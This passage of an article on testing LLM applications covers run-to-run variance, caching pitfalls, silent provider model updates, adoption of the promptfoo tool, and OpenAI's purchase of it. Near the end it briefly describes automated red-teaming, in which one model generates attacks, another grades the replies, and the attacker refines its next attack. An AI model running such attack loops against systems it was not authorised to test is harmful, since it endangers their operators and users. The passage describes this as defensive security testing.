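The 99% in that example is hypothetical, and recent measurements on harder tasks show much more variation. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. Code checked whether the right records had changed. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts but passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 passed 57.4% of single attempts and 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The gap between the two models was therefore about 9 points on single attempts and about 30 points on passing all 20 times.

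If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, Opus 5 would have passed almost none of them 20 times in a row. So it must complete about half of the tasks reliably, and most of the variation must come from the rest. These tasks involve many steps, and a chatbot that answers one question from a fixed page probably varies less.

Totals can hide this variation. *The test your agent never took*, a post by LayerLens, which sells evals, compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the same 500 coding tasks. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 tasks had different results, with 32 going from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail. Timeouts, rather than the model, may have caused some of these changes. McNemar's test gives a *p* of about 0.17, so the second run was not significantly better, as expected for two runs of the same model.

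A retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) found the same thing on a smaller scale. Opus 5 rejected nine of the 18 flawed mechanics items in one set the first time and eight the second, yet seven of the 18 verdicts had changed. None of its verdicts on the 18 sound versions changed. One newly failing case in a pull request is therefore weak evidence that the change caused the failure, and the developer should run that case several times on both the old and the new version.

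Promptfoo can repeat every test, but its cache can get in the way. By default it stores each model response for 14 days and reuses it when the same call comes up, according to Promptfoo's *Caching*. This saves money when a developer has edited only one of two prompts. It also means that a second run of an unchanged eval may simply replay the first, even with repeats switched on. To get five fresh responses for each cell, the developer has to turn the cache off:

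```
promptfoo eval --repeat 5 --no-cache
```

For the grid of 600 outputs, that means 3,000 calls.

### When the provider changes the model

Regressions can also appear when the team has changed nothing. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update their models without changing the names. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

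To recognise such a change, a developer needs to know how much the application's output varies when nothing has changed. An earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan's method also begins by comparing two samples from the same model to see how much apparent change is only noise. A team can do the same by running its test suite twice on the unchanged application.

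If CI runs only when someone edits the code, it won't detect a provider's model update until the next edit. Promptfoo's instructions for a CI system called Looper include a nightly run, which could detect the update sooner, but only with the cache off. Otherwise the run could reuse old responses for up to two weeks. The cache can also distort a before-and-after comparison of prompts. If the old prompt's results come from the cache and the new prompt's come from an updated model, a developer might attribute the effect of the update to the new wording.

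In the Hacker News thread, the user th0ma5 asked what recourse developers have once a test shows that the vendor changed something. Developers usually can't make the vendor restore the old model, but they can adjust the prompt or try another model, and compare the new results with those saved before the update.

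## How developers and AI companies received the practice

In September 2023, four months after Webster's post, Thoughtworks listed promptfoo in its Technology Radar, a regular survey of software tools and methods. It rated promptfoo "Assess", the rating for tools that teams should look into, which ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks recommended promptfoo to anyone who wanted to automate feedback on prompts and models, but gave no results from a project that had used it. Some teams that took it up have since published more detail.

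### What adopters tested

Semgrep's *Does your LLM thing work?* (2024) describes how the company, which makes code-scanning software, tests its AI assistant. The assistant used 14 chains of prompts for jobs such as labelling code by purpose and explaining how to fix a security flaw. The team first tested it by running the whole application, which was slow. Any change to the code might alter a prompt, so the team could not safely reuse stored replies and had to pay for every call again. It switched to testing only the step that sends a prompt and receives a reply, much as Webster advised for most evals.

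The team also wrote its own test scripts before it chose promptfoo. It gave them up because it didn't want to build a viewer for comparing replies or write new code for every model supplier it might try. With promptfoo, a test run took about a minute and showed each variant's correctness, style score, cost and speed. Code graded the labels, which have one right answer. For some written output, staff wrote a reference answer and GPT-4o judged whether the assistant's reply agreed with it. After at least six months of testing this way, Semgrep reported that it could "upgrade with confidence" on the day a new model came out.

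The hardest part was keeping the tests in step with the live product. Promptfoo reads prompts and inputs through its configuration file, but the assistant's prompts were in the application and its inputs came from customers' accounts. The team wrote a script that copies the current prompts into promptfoo before each run. Without this step, a team's tests could pass for a prompt it no longer uses. Some features also depend on what a customer has done before, and the team doubted it could invent about 100 realistic account histories, so it saved a random sample of real inputs for up to six months. Discord, by contrast, had decided against feeding live conversations back into its evals.

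QA.tech, which sells an AI agent that tests other companies' software, also built prompt tests from stored records of the agent's work. Shulyayeva explains in *How we're approaching LLM prompt evaluation at QA.tech* that the agent works in stages, such as reasoning, acting and updating its list of test steps, and that the company stores the input and result of each stage. To test a new prompt, developers tag some of these records and run the prompt on the old inputs. An LLM grader then decides whether the new steps match the ones the developers wanted. Shulyayeva called this a quick first version and said it had "already caught a few prompt issues", including a change that broke the output format. This is direct evidence of tests catching regressions, though only a few.

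The programmer Simon Willison tried the tool on tests that Dave Guarino had written to measure how well LLMs answer questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, whose rules differ from state to state. One question asks whether a person with a drug felony conviction can get benefits in Kentucky, and code looks for "YES" in the reply. Another question is from someone turned down for having too much income, and an LLM grader checks that the reply mentions an appeal or a hearing. The questions and expected answers are in a Google Sheet, so someone who knows the benefit rules can correct them without editing code.

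The run took a few minutes and cost less than $3.28. Promptfoo reported a pass rate of 44.57%, which is misleading because the total includes errors. Willison (2025) explains in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* that 78 outputs passed, 47 failed and 50 were errors, because he had saved the access key for Google's models under the wrong name. Without the errors, the pass rate is 78 out of 125, or 62.4%. Willison thought promptfoo might be the most mature open-source option at the time, but this was a first impression, and he drew no conclusion about which model to trust with questions about benefits.

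AI companies began teaching with promptfoo too. Promptfoo lists a nine-lesson Anthropic course, an OpenAI session and an IBM project, all from 2024, and an Amazon Web Services workshop from 2025. These companies have a commercial reason to promote evals, because customers who can test a new model quickly are more likely to switch to it.

### Whether the products got better

None of these accounts measures how testing affected customers, which Semgrep says is difficult. Semgrep distinguishes between laboratory measures, which include evals; feedback, such as thumbs up or down; and behaviour, such as whether customers fix security flaws faster. Ideally, a feature is built to change behaviour. But when the AI does only a small part of a larger job, its effect on behaviour is also small, and detecting it takes a lot of users. Semgrep considers it acceptable not to aim for behaviour measures in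 such cases, so its confidence in new models rests on their test results.

After more than 100 interviews in 2024 with engineers building on LLMs, Allen Pike concluded that automatic evals were among the biggest factors in how far a team or feature could go. Pike's article gives no counts or comparisons to support that conclusion, and Pike was developing an eval product to sell. The article is more useful as a description of how teams worked. Most started by changing a prompt, releasing it and watching the ratings, and Pike had heard of teams where even correcting a typo in a prompt caused regressions. Teams that ran evals had generally built their own tools, so promptfoo's user numbers are a poor measure of how common the practice is.

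Later surveys suggest that many teams still work without a written test set. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents had real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Fifteen had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Four of the other five had built their sets from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

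One team used no automated methods and adjusted each client's agent by hand in response to feedback. In the researchers' separate survey, 31 practitioners with deployed agents answered a question about how they evaluate outputs. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM graders and 42% used rules in code, with many teams using more than one method.

Pan and colleagues also found that teams get by with so few tests by limiting what the agent can do and keeping a person involved. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before someone intervened. One agent that investigates software faults can only write reports, which engineers then review. Good test sets also took a lot of work to build, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling data. The team behind an agent that handles insurance approvals may learn that an output was wrong only when a patient's treatment is delayed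 or money is lost.

This is a serious argument against requiring evals for every LLM application. If an expert reads each output before anyone acts on it, a test suite adds less. Discord could not have someone approve each of Clyde's replies, so Webster's advice fits that kind of product much better. The interviews can't show whether test sets improve an agent's chances, because all 20 agents had already reached users. They also date from 2025, and teams may have changed their habits since.

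Companies without tests may find it harder to tell whether a new model improves their product. *AlphaEval* (2026), which proposes a way to turn companies' real tasks into benchmarks, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products, seven had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, and these totals don't show whether companies with better tests were more confident. Still, Semgrep says its evals resolved the same doubt about model updates.

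Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects on GitHub in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They found that quality checks concentrated on basic functions and on restricting risky actions. Tests rarely covered attacks, unusual conditions or failures that develop over several tool calls. The study covered only public repositories, so it would not include companies' private evals.

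### From tuning prompts to security

Promptfoo grew quickly by its own count. It claimed more than 125,000 developers in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, from March 2026, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that more than 350,000 developers had ever used the tool and 130,000 were active each month. The two totals may not be comparable, because the earlier one may not include past users. Neither total separates developers who compare prompts from those who test security, which had become the company's main business by then.

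The 2023 post is about tuning prompts, and Thoughtworks didn't mention security in its entry that September. By August 2024, Webster was on a16z's podcast promoting red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. Webster and D'Angelo say they founded the company that year to help developers test AI applications systematically, then "quickly realized" that security and safety tests held up launches more often than anything else, especially at large companies. This fits Webster's experience with launch reviews at Discord.

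Webster explained the change on the Latent Space podcast in October 2025. Summify's *Breaking AI to Fix It* (2025), a machine-written summary of the episode, reports his view that evals were becoming "table stakes" and commodities, and that the company preferred not to compete in a crowded market. The exact words may be the summary's, but Promptfoo also describes the episode as covering why it "shifted from evals to AI security". It is plausible that evals are "table stakes" in the market for eval tools, in the sense that every supplier has to offer them and few can charge much for them. The phrase would be a poor description of what teams do, since 15 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews had no test set.

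Security testing of this kind is still similar to an eval. According to Summify, one model writes attacks suited to the application, another grades the replies, and the first uses those grades to improve its next attack. This can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but it depends heavily on an LLM grader.

Some later accounts give security as the original motive. In *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) quotes Webster: "We started Promptfoo because developers needed a practical way to secure AI systems." The Next Web says he built the tool after finding that existing security scanners couldn't handle LLMs. The blurb for AI + a16z's *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines* says he built it after watching 200 million Discord users "systematically dismantle" his agent, Clyde. But 200 million is the number of users Discord launched Clyde to, and they can't all have attacked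 it.

The 2023 post is better evidence of why the tool exists, because Webster wrote it at the time and it is about choosing between prompts. Security is a more convincing explanation for what the company became from 2024. Webster may mean the company when he talks about starting Promptfoo, though he and D'Angelo put systematic testing first in their statement about the company too.

### OpenAI's purchase and the end of its own Evals

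OpenAI announced on March 9, 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. The announcement mentions evaluation throughout, but security comes first in its list of planned features.

OpenAI was recommending written tests well before it bought a company that made a tool for them. Its own eval product, Evals, let developers upload test inputs, choose graders and read the results in an online dashboard. OpenAI's guide to the product compares the process to behaviour-driven development, a relative of TDD in which a team specifies how a system should behave before building it.

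On June 3 OpenAI announced that it would close Evals and recommended promptfoo as the replacement. Existing users' evals would become read-only on October 31, and the platform would shut down on November 30. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) tells developers to recreate their prompts, test cases and graders by hand in a promptfoo configuration file. It warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems, and advises developers to validate any recreated grader, especially an LLM grader, before relying on it to detect regressions.

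The warning matters because a new grader can change the score even when the application stays the same. Suppose the bank's chatbot passes 90% of its tests in Evals and 84% after the move. The chatbot may have got worse, or the new grader may be stricter. To find out, the developer can run the new grader on the old outputs and compare its verdicts with the old grader's, case by case. Rerunning the whole eval would also produce new replies, so a change in the score could come from either the replies or the grader.

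At least one developer found the move confusing. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user cboisen was looking for a button that, according to the guide at the time, would export an eval as a working promptfoo configuration. The user could export only a file of results. Another participant, Mark G., explained that such a file is useful for comparing past runs but doesn't contain enough to run the eval again, and that only some evals could be exported as configurations.

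It is unclear whether OpenAI's Evals platform closed on time. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns marked it "Read-only" in mid-November, so the first stage had gone ahead. On December 1, Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, still described November 30 as the scheduled date. Gonzales was more concerned about teams that hadn't moved off the platform, because their release systems might keep approving releases after the tests had stopped running. This could easily happen with a CI script that ignores errors.

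The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, less than two weeks after the scheduled end of Evals. The company advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. This comparison is a small eval, and even a team whose application works well has reason to run it if the application uses one of the retiring models.

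OpenAI closed other hosted tools on the same schedule, including one that stored developers' prompts. In *Deprecation notice*, the forum thread about stored prompts, one participant complained that OpenAI hadn't really explained the closures and was making more work for developers. The same person saw one advantage in moving everything into a team's own code, where OpenAI can't shut it down. Webster had argued in 2024 for keeping evals on the developer's own machine, and the closure of Evals is a good reason to do so.

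### A test tool that belongs to one of the companies it tests

OpenAI now owns promptfoo, which developers use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. The Next Web pointed out that people had adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to developers rather than to any one vendor. Promptfoo's website listed teams at two of those competitors, Anthropic and Google, among the tool's users.

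TinyFish put the objection more sharply in a short, unsigned commentary: "That neutrality was the product." TinyFish noted that the default grader for promptfoo's security tests ran on GPT-5, and that nobody had announced any separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's business platform. Anyone could copy the open-source code and develop it independently, but TinyFish doubted that the project's 248 contributors and large corporate users would move to a copy.

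Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI's record makes this promise somewhat more credible, because its old platform also let developers test other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*. But OpenAI later decided to close that platform, which shows the limits of such a promise.

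TinyFish gives no example of a result that favoured OpenAI. An assertion that checks a reply for "$15" will give the same result whoever owns promptfoo, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. The default LLM grader leaves more room for bias, since it may end up marking its own outputs. A team comparing GPT with Claude can avoid this by choosing a grader from a third company. Slow support for competitors' new models would be harder to work around, because the team would have to write the connection itself or move its test cases to another tool.
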